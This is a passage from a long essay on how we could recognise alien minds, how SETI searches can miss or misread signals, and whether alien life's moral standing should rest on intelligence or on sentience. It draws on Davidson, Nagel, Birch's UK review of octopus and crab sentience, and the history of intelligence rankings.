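The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think the strong claim hardly makes sense. In his 1974 paper *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he argued that to work out what strangers mean, we have to assume they are mostly right about their surroundings. If they make the same sound whenever a rabbit runs past, we guess that it means something like "rabbit" because we assume they have seen the rabbit too. If we could interpret nothing a creature uttered, we would have no grounds for calling its sounds a language, because any evidence that they could not be translated would be equally good evidence that they were not speech.

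Davidson considered a case that might seem to give us evidence of a language we can't translate. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If a Saturnian said so, he thought, we should start to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly.

Davidson also thought that a creature without language could not have thoughts, which is hard to believe of an octopus that levers a container round a bend. His argument doesn't depend on that view. Intelligence in the cognitive sense includes solving problems, and we can't tell that a creature has solved a problem unless we have some idea what the problem was. If we could never identify anything an object was trying to do, we would have no more reason to call it intelligent than to call a thunderstorm intelligent.

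Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may extend beyond anything we can conceive. He imagined a world in which everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. These people could never understand general relativity, but it would still be true. If one of them argued, like Davidson, that it makes no sense to talk of truths they could never grasp, he would be wrong. Nagel thought we could easily be in the same position relative to some higher beings.

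Nagel's and Davidson's arguments conflict less than they seem to. Nagel gives us good reason to accept that there could be minds we can't conceive of. But there is also good reason to think, as Davidson argues, that we could never identify one, because any grounds for calling it a mind would be a way of recognising it. So the strong claim may be true, but nobody could ever support it with an example. Nagel's nine-year-olds also suggest that we could recognise a superior mind, since a child who can't follow the physics can still see that the adults have built a rocket.

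### Does an undetectable intelligence make any difference?

*Life, its origin, and its distribution* (2025) proposes that intelligent life already surrounds us, some of it much more intelligent than we are, and that we can't yet detect or understand it. This follows from the free energy principle, a theory that anything that persists behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings. Under so broad a definition, almost every living thing is intelligent, so we are bound to have missed some intelligence. The paper itself cites evidence that only a minority of life scientists accept that organisms in general are intelligent.

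People are also bad at predicting what they will never be able to detect. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight.

Something our telescopes can't detect may still be detectable in principle. *Three Versions of the Third Law* (Tarter, Rummel and colleagues, 2018) mentions the novelist Karl Schroeder's suggestion that any sufficiently advanced technology is "indistinguishable from Nature". Machines that wasted nothing would give off no waste heat or stray signals detectable from another star, but a visitor to the planet might still find them without much trouble.

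An intelligence that no method could ever detect would not affect how we classify the life we find, and calling it intelligent would not help us predict its behaviour. Its possible existence would only limit what we can conclude from a search that finds nothing. Astronomers who had searched every nearby star without success could not rule out an intelligence they were unable to recognise.

Overlooking an intelligence that we could detect is a practical problem, because our records may already contain one misclassified as interference or a mat of microbes. A better test could correct the error.

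### Aliens who overlook us

Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, consider the reverse question of whether aliens would recognise our intelligence. They accept the common assumption that aliens able to cross interstellar space would be more intelligent than we are. They do not accept two other common assumptions, that the aliens' intelligence would include ours as an earlier stage and that the aliens would therefore see that we are intelligent. They compare our position with that of fish, which might be as intelligent as we are by some measure that people have never thought of.

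Szocik and Abylkasymova suggest that aliens might not be looking for intelligence like ours. On their account, humans became intelligent to make up for being born defenceless, without claws or armour. A species with better natural equipment might solve the same problems with its body and use its intelligence for something else. They infer that such a species would not recognise our buildings, equations or art as the work of intelligent beings, or perhaps of any living beings.

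That inference goes too far, because aliens could have a low opinion of us and still notice that somebody built London, just as we can see that termites built a mound without thinking that termites are clever. Travellers from another star would also have to notice our satellites to avoid hitting them. The paper's title states that aliens would be unable to recognise us, but the text more accurately presents this as a thought experiment. The paper does usefully point out that even a brilliant observer can fail to recognise a mind by looking for the wrong thing.

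Szocik and Abylkasymova think it might be safer for us if aliens failed to recognise our intelligence. Some writers fear that every civilisation would destroy any other it found, in case the other struck first, and beings who seemed unintelligent would not appear to pose that threat. But aliens landing a spacecraft might kill people as casually as we tread on insects, or they might destroy any life at all to stop it from becoming intelligent later. Szocik and Abylkasymova advise avoiding detection.

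### What present searches would miss

We can check the weak claim against Earth. When the Galileo spacecraft flew past in 1990 on its way to Jupiter, Sagan and his team used its instruments to look for life here. As Tarter and colleagues recall, one of the strongest pieces of evidence was a pulsed, narrow-band radio transmission, which pointed to intelligent life in particular. If the same spacecraft had passed in 1790, it could have detected oxygen and vegetation but no radio transmissions, even though a billion people lived here. It could not have detected whales or octopuses in either year.

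Ocean animals on other worlds would be at least as hard to find. Tarter and colleagues ask whether we would recognise creatures like the ones Arthur C. Clarke imagined in Europa's ocean, and whether tools designed for life as we know it would detect them. *Marine Science Can Contribute to the Search for Extra-Terrestrial Life* (2024) explains that researchers give priority to single-celled life, which is much more likely, and so neglect instruments for observing larger creatures. Sound recorders, bioluminescence sensors and cameras that record many wavelengths could reveal behaviour. A probe that only tested the water for organic molecules might show that something lived there, but not whether it was a bacterium or something like a dolphin.

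We could also miss minds that work slowly. A Europa lander that NASA has studied would run on batteries for about 20 days, so something in the ice that took a month to respond to a touch would seem inert for the whole mission. People already tend to see slow things as having less of a mind.

Radio searches have a similar blind spot. A common method is to point the telescope at a star for five minutes and then away from it for five, three times. Astronomers keep a signal only if it appears every time the telescope points at the star and never when it points away, which removes most interference from Earth. Suppose a beacon flashed for one minute a day. The telescope would catch part of the flash only if it began during one of the three periods on the star or in the minute before one, a chance of 18 minutes in 1,440, or 1 in 80. Even then, astronomers would discard the signal because it would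 appear only once.

Tomaswick (2026), in *Are We Missing Alien Lighthouses?*, reports a proposal by Dániel Apai, Chia-Lung Lin and Kevin Wagner to look for beacons with long pulses. A civilisation careful with its resources might find these simpler to send than the extremely short laser flashes our most advanced technology can produce.

One-off events are harder still to recognise. Long (2019), who calls himself an outsider to the field, complains in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* that astronomers set such signals aside because scientists want to repeat their observations. He also thinks they neglect emissions from industry and spacecraft engines. In 1977 a radio telescope in Ohio recorded a strong narrow-band signal for 72 seconds, and nobody has detected it since. Astronomers have reasonably left it unexplained, but they would have to treat an alien transmitter that swept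 past us once a century the same way.

Every search for alien intelligence depends on assumptions. The psychologists Döbler and Carbon (2024), in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs*, point out that we can find only aliens whose behaviour is compatible with our methods. They consider it reasonable to ask what any maker of detectable technology would need, such as a body that can manipulate materials and an environment that permits it, but not to conclude that aliens will colonise the galaxy because humans colonised continents. They also argue that refusing to generalise from Earth at all may be the most Earth-centred position, because it treats life here as a special case.

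### Mindscapes and fireflies

In her 2016 paper *Alien Mindscapes*, the astrobiologist Nathalie Cabrol wrote that "we have only been searching for other versions of ourselves" (quoted in Scientific American's *Life as We Don't Know It*). She wanted biologists, computer scientists and social scientists to join astronomers in working out what aliens might be like, starting from how life and its environment shape each other. According to the SETI Institute's *Nathalie Cabrol broadens the approach to the question*, she proposed a "Virtual Institute" where they could do this and suggest new places to look.

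Cabrol's proposal is a plan for research more than a method of detection, and its premises are in tension. She says that each world is a unique experiment and that advanced intelligent life is probably plentiful. But if every world is unique, we can't infer from Earth how often intelligence arises.

Cabrol organised a workshop in 2018 to pursue the idea, and some participants shared Djorgovski's hope that computers could pick out oddities for us. Scientific American's *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Find Alien Intelligence?* describes software that does this by grouping data without preset categories. This helps only with signals that are already in the data, so the software would miss a flash that happened while the telescope was pointing elsewhere. People also still choose which measurements the software compares.

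A firefly flashes to attract others of its species, and its pattern has to stand out from everything else that glimmers at night. In *A firefly-inspired model for detecting the alien*, Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to alien signals among pulsars, which are dead stars that spin and sweep beams of radio waves past us at very regular intervals. They used pulsar data from the Australia Telescope National Facility as the natural background, then simulated sequences of pulses that evolved to be unlike those of the pulsars around Earth.

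They found that a signal need not be complicated to stand out, and that we would not have to decipher it. Suppose every pulsar in part of the sky flashes steadily and is bright for about a twentieth of each cycle. A source that was bright for half of each cycle would be conspicuous even if it carried no message. Searchers could therefore look for contrast with the background instead of prime numbers or grammar. This avoids the problem Rescher and Lem raised, because it doesn't require aliens to share our science or concepts.

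Brooks and colleagues still assume that the senders benefit from being noticed, as fireflies do, and that they use pulses our telescopes can record. They also assume that the signals stand out against our sky, since their model measures contrast with the pulsars around Earth, and aliens elsewhere might see different pulsars. The sequences are simulated, so they illustrate what a beacon could look like but are not evidence that anyone has built one.

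### Missed minds and false alarms

The discovery of the first pulsar raised a false alarm about alien intelligence. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, found a radio source that pulsed every 1.3 seconds. She and her supervisor, Antony Hewish, briefly nicknamed it LGM-1, for "little green men", as Kalau (2026) recounts in *In 1967, a Cambridge graduate student found a radio signal*. Bell soon found a similar source in another part of the sky. A new kind of star seemed much more likely than two civilisations sending the same kind of signal at the same time.

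The pulsar discovered in 1967 is awkward for the firefly model, because it was natural but contrasted sharply with everything astronomers knew. Contrast is good evidence of a beacon only if we already know what nature can produce. The Martian canals were a different kind of false alarm, since they did not exist, but in both cases people were ready to see intelligence in an unfamiliar pattern.

Searchers who relax their criteria will miss fewer aliens but raise more false alarms. Suppose a survey finds a million unusual signals, of which 100 come from aliens. A lenient test that detects 90 percent of the alien signals and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the rest will pick out 90 alien signals and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its finds will be real. A strict test that detects half of the alien signals and wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 of the rest will pick out 50 alien signals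 and about 100 false ones, so about one in three of its finds will be real, but it will miss 50 alien signals.

If real signals are rarer, both tests do worse. With one real signal in the million, the strict test would still pick out about 100 false signals and have only a 50% chance of including the real one. Astronomers have never confirmed a real signal, so they can't tell how rare they are.

The essay on artificial intelligence in Scientific American concludes that "anything we encounter could be first contact with intelligent life". This is harmless as advice to stay curious, but every signal in the survey would pass it as a test for intelligence. A wider idea of intelligence is useful only if evidence could show that a claim based on it is wrong. Von Frisch's account of the bees' dance was a good one because it predicted where the bees would fly, and that prediction could have failed.

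Searchers can use a lenient test to decide which candidates to examine again and a strict one to decide which to announce. The Declaration of Principles similarly calls for independent facilities to check a candidate before discoverers announce it. Using two tests takes some telescope time but puts very little credibility at risk. It works for anything that repeats or stays where it is, including an animal that a probe can visit again, but not for the Ohio signal, which nobody has detected again in almost fifty years.

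## Should our treatment of alien life depend on its intelligence?

If scientists confirm that an animal lives under the ice of Europa, somebody will have to decide whether they may catch it, cut it open or only watch it. The 2026 Declaration of Principles would probably not help, because it covers only intelligent life. Philosophers would ask whether the animal has moral standing, meaning that it matters for its own sake. A cat has moral standing because burning it would wrong the cat itself, whereas burning a painting would wrong only the people who cared about it.

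Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral standing. The main candidates are being alive, being sentient, having interests or plans, being a rational agent and being intelligent. The table shows which of four hypothetical aliens would have moral standing on each view: a microbe, an animal like an octopus, a colony that solves problems as ants do, and an ocean-dweller that reasons as well as a person but makes no tools or signals that we would notice.

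| Ground of standing | Microbe | Octopus-like animal | Colony | Silent reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive | Yes | Yes | Its members, perhaps also the whole | Yes |
| Sentience | Almost certainly not | Probably | Its members, if they feel | Only if it has experiences |
| Interests or plans | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
| Rational agency | No | No | No | Yes, if it can grasp a duty |
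| Intelligence (cognitive sense) | No | Yes | To a small degree | Yes |
| Intelligence (SETI sense) | No | No | No | No |

### Life, feelings and plans

Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and theologian, based his ethics on "reverence for life", which extends to every living thing. The philosopher Paul Taylor defended a similar view in 1986, arguing that a plant can do well or badly whether or not it cares. Nautilus has reported a proposal, made mainly with microbes in mind, to recognise that all life in the cosmos has an inherent right to exist. We can't live by this view without making many exceptions, because even boiling water kills bacteria. Its defenders usually reply that killing needs a good reason. But they then have to say how strong that reason must be for killing a microbe or an octopus, and they can't decide this by asking whether something is alive, since both are.

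We could have strong reasons to protect an alien microbe even if it had no moral standing. If it had a separate origin from life on Earth, destroying it before anyone had studied it would lose information we could not get anywhere else. Von Hegner (2019), in *Astrobiology and Astrophilosophy*, asks whether humans would have a right to colonise an inhabited planet or whether it would belong to the life there. Collecting plenty of samples before settling the planet could satisfy someone who values the microbes only for science, but not someone who thinks they matter for their own sake.

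*Moral Circle Explosion* (Sebo, 2022) says that many philosophers used to believe only rational agents have moral standing, but that many now think sentience is enough. Jeremy Bentham gave the classic statement of this newer view in the 1780s, when he wrote that the question about animals was not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. Peter Singer applies it to aliens in *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (Nautilus, 2017). He thinks equal amounts of pain are equally bad, whatever the species or home planet of the being that feels it.

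Singer asks his students whether scientists would have been right to kill and dissect E.T., the alien in Steven Spielberg's film, if the research were extremely interesting. They all say no. Singer thinks E.T. is a good test because people have no history of eating his kind, so they have no habit to defend. However, E.T. is friendly, talks and has large eyes. The students' answer shows that they don't limit moral concern to humans, but it doesn't show whether they care about E.T.'s feelings, his intelligence or his resemblance to a child.

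It is hard to tell what can suffer. Singer says we recognise suffering by analogy with our own, and that a shared evolutionary origin makes the analogy more reliable, but an alien would probably have a separate origin. People have made terrible mistakes about suffering even in other humans. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that babies could not feel pain.

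Singer would give a being the benefit of the doubt wherever possible, but count its pain for less when we are unsure it can feel any. Suppose drilling through ice would hurt an animal if it could feel pain, and biologists put the chance that it can at 20 percent. We would then give its pain a fifth of the usual weight, so hurting a thousand such animals would be as bad as hurting 200 that we knew could feel pain. The rule is sensible, but for an animal with no relatives on Earth, the 20 percent would be little more than a guess.

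Tom Regan thought that moral standing depends on more than feeling. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he argued that a being has rights if it is the "subject of a life", with desires, memories, some sense of its own future and the ability to pursue goals. An octopus-like animal might qualify. A colony is harder to judge, because ants will move their nest to a better site even though perhaps no ant wants the colony as a whole to be better off. If pursuing a goal were enough, a thermostat would have rights, so Regan's view must require goals that matter to the being pursuing them, which brings it close to requiring sentience again.

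### Kant and the better aliens

Immanuel Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves, and that everything else is a thing with only relative value. By "rational" he meant able to recognise a moral duty and act on it, which takes much more than cleverness. He took the existence of rational beings on other planets seriously, and his ethics would include them but give no direct protection to the microbe, the octopus-like animal or the colony. Kant objected to cruelty to dogs only because he thought it made people harder towards each other.

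The main difficulty is that some humans are not rational agents in Kant's sense. Babies can't recognise a duty, and some people with profound intellectual disabilities never will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, if we may not kill or experiment on these people, an animal's lack of rationality can't by itself justify experimenting on it. Some philosophers reply that babies have the potential to reason, but not every human does. Others appeal to membership of a rational species, which would make an individual's moral standing depend on what other members of its species can do. Christine Korsgaard, herself a Kantian, argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that animals are ends in themselves too, because things can be good or bad for them as they can for us.

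Ćirković and Katić (2023) use rational agency to ask whether some aliens might have a higher moral status than humans. They divide possible beings into those that can't reason morally, those that can but, like humans, sometimes fail to act on their reasoning, and "post-persons", who always act on it. They argue that we are likely to meet post-persons. Earth-like planets are typically about 2 billion years older than Earth, so other civilisations are probably older than ours. Any technological civilisation can destroy itself, for example in a nuclear war, and Ćirković and Katić think that moral improvement is the best protection. The survivors should therefore be mostly post-persons, who could teach us. They conclude that we have a moral duty to support SETI.

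The argument is ingenious, but survival is weak evidence of virtue. A civilisation could avoid nuclear war because one ruthless government had killed all its rivals. It is also unclear why better behaviour should give anyone a higher moral status. A broken leg hurts a thief as much as a saint, and doctors treat both. Ćirković and Katić make a stronger case that we could learn from such beings, which doesn't require ranking them above us. They also admit that even a very broad idea of personhood might not fit minds that evolved separately.

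### Cleverness without feeling

Few modern philosophers defend intelligence alone as the basis of moral standing, but people who write about aliens often begin with it. The essay *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, published by Counterbalance, concentrates on life "we deem to be intelligent" and then sorts it into different moral communities. SETI's sense of intelligence would exclude a being that reasons but builds nothing. The cognitive sense would include it, but that test is also seriously flawed, because a being can feel without being clever and might be clever without feeling.

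A newborn baby can solve hardly any problems but can feel severe pain, and we would be horrified by a hospital that gave less anaesthetic to patients with lower IQ scores. IBM took apart the chess computer Deep Blue without anyone thinking it had been wronged. An alien machine might be far more capable than Deep Blue and feel just as little. If we protected aliens according to their intelligence, we might take great care of such a machine while dissecting a less intelligent animal that could feel pain.

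A less extreme view is that sentience gives a being moral standing, but rationality and self-awareness give its interests extra weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes such theories, which put human interests first when they conflict with those of animals. It would be reasonable to save a person before a crab from a burning boat, but we can explain this by what the person would lose, such as decades of friendships and plans, without saying that the same pain matters more in a more intelligent being.

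Beings that reason but cannot suffer are a hard case for people who think only suffering matters morally. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines Vulcans, who are conscious and think as we do but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one merely to save time on a journey. If he is right, a being can have moral standing without being able to suffer. But his example doesn't support intelligence as the test either, because Vulcans are also conscious. Without consciousness, they would be much more like the chess computer Deep Blue.

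Any of these tests also needs a cut-off. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and cognitive ability both come in degrees, so a theory needs a reason for how much of a property is enough as well as for which property counts. Sentience has some advantage because even a small amount of pain gives us a reason not to cause it. There is no comparable reason to protect an animal that solves four puzzles out of ten but not one that solves three.

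### How the United Kingdom judged octopuses and crabs

The British government has already had to decide how to treat animals very unlike us. It commissioned a review from a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and of crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives. They did not require a sentient animal to reflect on its feelings or understand those of others. They then looked for eight kinds of evidence that an animal:

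- has nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage or the threat of it
- has brain regions that combine information from different senses
- has nerve pathways connecting the two
- responds differently to harm when painkillers, anaesthetics or its own body chemicals act on its nervous system
- weighs a threat against a possible reward
- guards or tends the injured part of its body
- learns to link harm with neutral signals, or learns new ways to avoid it
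- values painkillers or anaesthetics when it is injured

Birch and colleagues did not think any single item proved sentience, because a nociceptor can trigger a reflex without any feeling. They gave more weight to the last item, as illustrated by Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment on pygmy octopuses. Octopuses she injected with acid came to prefer the chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while octopuses not injected with acid showed no such preference.

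The team called the evidence of sentience very strong if they had high or very high confidence that a group of animals met at least seven criteria, strong if it met five or six, and substantial if it met three or four. Octopuses met seven, true crabs five, squid and cuttlefish four, and lobsters three. The team was never confident that a group had failed a criterion. Their doubts came from a lack of good experiments. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, an updated review by much of the same team (Schnell, Browning and colleagues), again credited octopuses with seven criteria and squid and cuttlefish with four.

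The team assessed sentience, not intelligence. None of its criteria is about tool use, puzzle solving or brain size, and crabs came out slightly ahead of cuttlefish, although cuttlefish had passed a version of the marshmallow test. That doesn't mean crabs feel more, because the grades measure only the strength of the evidence, and researchers have studied pain more in crabs. Learning is among the criteria because some kinds of it seem to require conscious experience in humans. So even if an alien's moral standing depended only on whether it could feel, its ability to learn could be evidence that it does, though an animal that learns poorly might still feel pain.

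Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including species that nobody had tested. They pointed out that British law already protected every vertebrate based on detailed research on a few species, such as laboratory rats. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported that the government agreed on 19 November 2021 to extend its sentience bill to include these animals. The bill became law in April 2022 as the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, which defines "animal" as any vertebrate except humans, any cephalopod and any decapod.

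The Act itself gives animals modest help. It set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether the government has properly considered animals' welfare in its policies, and a minister must answer each report within three months of parliamentary sitting time. The Act doesn't ban boiling lobsters alive. In January 2026, the committee complained in *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* that the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which prohibits cruelty, still left out cephalopods and decapods. Researchers could also perform painful experiments on crabs without the licences they would need for octopuses.

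A list of animal groups would not help with aliens. British law defines vertebrates as members of one branch of Earth's family tree, so a Europan animal would not be a vertebrate even if it had a backbone. Testing for the eight criteria used by Birch's team would work better, but not perfectly. A painkiller that acts on our nerves might do nothing to an alien's, or poison it. Biologists could more easily check whether the animal guarded a wound, or put up with a threat for a large reward but not for a small one. Birch's team also checked that its criteria were reasonable against Earth's animals, since laboratory rats meet all eight and jellyfish convincingly meet none, but nobody could make the same check for life on Europa.

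### Where intelligence should count

Even if intelligence doesn't give a being moral standing, it can affect what harms the being. An animal that explores and solves problems may suffer in a bare tank where a sea anemone would not, and killing a being with plans for next year also thwarts those plans. But more intelligence doesn't always mean more suffering. We can tell a person that an injection will take only a second, while a captured wild animal can't know that the people holding it don't mean to eat it.

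Intelligence also matters for consent. In the 1950s Andrew Haley, an American lawyer, argued that we shouldn't base our dealings with aliens on the golden rule, because they might not want what we want. He proposed treating them as they would want to be treated. We could ask the silent reasoner what it wanted, if we ever learned how, and its refusal would settle some questions. We could only observe what an octopus-like animal approached and avoided. To make an agreement, both sides would also have to understand what a promise is.

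Responsibility depends on mental abilities too. We don't blame a shark for killing a diver, but we might blame an alien that understood what it was doing and had alternatives. General cleverness would not be enough, because a brilliant chess player who did not know that other beings can be hurt would not be responsible in the same way. A cleverer being might have more duties than a simpler one without having a stronger claim to protection.

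### Rankings that served the people at the top

These limits matter because people have often used intelligence to decide who may rule. In the essay *Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave writes that calling someone intelligent or not is "always also a judgment on what they are permitted to do". He traces the history in more detail in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). Aristotle argued that some people are born to rule and others to obey, and that reason sets the rulers apart. He thought free men had more of it than slaves or women, and humans more than other animals.

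Cave thinks this argument became attractive again from the seventeenth century, when Europeans needed to justify conquering and enslaving people elsewhere. They took their own ships, guns and machines as proof of superior minds, and the lack of such things as a sign that other peoples could not govern themselves. SETI researchers also infer intelligence from technology, which is harmless as a way of finding alien life. The danger comes from treating a lack of technology as a lack of intelligence, and then using that to justify mistreatment.

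In the nineteenth century, scientists tried to justify these rankings by measuring skulls, but the data did not support them. Francis Galton then argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability is inherited and determines who succeeds. He later coined "eugenics" for improving the human stock by breeding, and eugenicists used intelligence tests to decide who was fit to have children.

Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test to find French schoolchildren who needed extra teaching. American psychologists in the eugenics movement adapted it to rank everybody. They tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank "Nordic" people above other Europeans and all Europeans above black Americans. His book helped the campaign for stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe as the Nazis were gaining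 power. Brigham later admitted that his analysis had no basis.

### What Indigenous scholars told SETI researchers

In 2018 Breakthrough Listen, the largest SETI project, asked four Indigenous studies scholars what they most wanted SETI scientists to know about making contact. *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (Atalay, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) is the answer they gave that May. They objected to the project's talk of "intelligent" and "advanced" civilisations. They wrote that cultures "are not either intelligent or not", and that a society excellent at long-range signalling need not be ahead in anything else. They agreed with Tarter that SETI scientists should admit they are searching for technology.

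Their only formal recommendation was that the project write a statement of research ethics before it found anything. They wanted it to cover the reasons for seeking contact, the harm contact might do, and the right of all life to refuse contact. They pointed out that after Europeans reached the Americas, good intentions often did not prevent disease, death and destruction.

Atalay and colleagues called the intention to make contact immoral as things stood. That seems too harsh for a project that mostly listens, since a telescope here can't hurt anyone on another planet. But they had already argued that contact is a long process that begins with watching and listening, and the project's own draft had said it was "attempting to make contact". A right to refuse contact would also be hard to apply to microbes, since they can't refuse anything. It makes more sense as a duty for visitors to stay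 away from places where they might do serious damage. A probe to Europa could do such damage even if the mission never encountered an intelligent being.

Kim TallBear, one of the four, said that some SETI researchers were dismissive and talked among themselves during the presentation, according to Undark's *Decolonizing the Search for Extraterrestrial Life* (2022). This is one speaker's experience of the meeting, and we can infer little from it about how most of the audience responded.

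### Misused or invalid?

A concept can be valid even if people have misused it. Chemists made poison gas, for example, but their theory of gases was correct. Cave says that the history doesn't discredit all research on mental testing, and he takes no side on the science of general intelligence. Showing that a measure of intelligence is invalid takes evidence about the measure itself. Skull size failed because it didn't fit the facts. The army tests were poor evidence of inherited differences partly because immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, which suggests that the tests rewarded familiarity with American life. The g factor in humans has much better support, although it can't rank species.

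The colonial argument would have failed even with a perfect test of intelligence. Thomas Jefferson, who enslaved hundreds of people, wrote in an 1809 letter that although Isaac Newton surpassed others in understanding, "he was not therefore lord of the person or property of others". Accurate proof that one being solves problems better than another doesn't establish that it may treat the other as it likes.

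Jefferson argued that greater intelligence does not give anyone the right to rule others. Anyone who disagrees would have to let more intelligent aliens rule us. Szocik and Abylkasymova imagine aliens so different that they would not see any intelligence in humans. If those aliens protected only beings they considered intelligent, they would not protect us, although we would suffer just as much as if they had recognised our intelligence.
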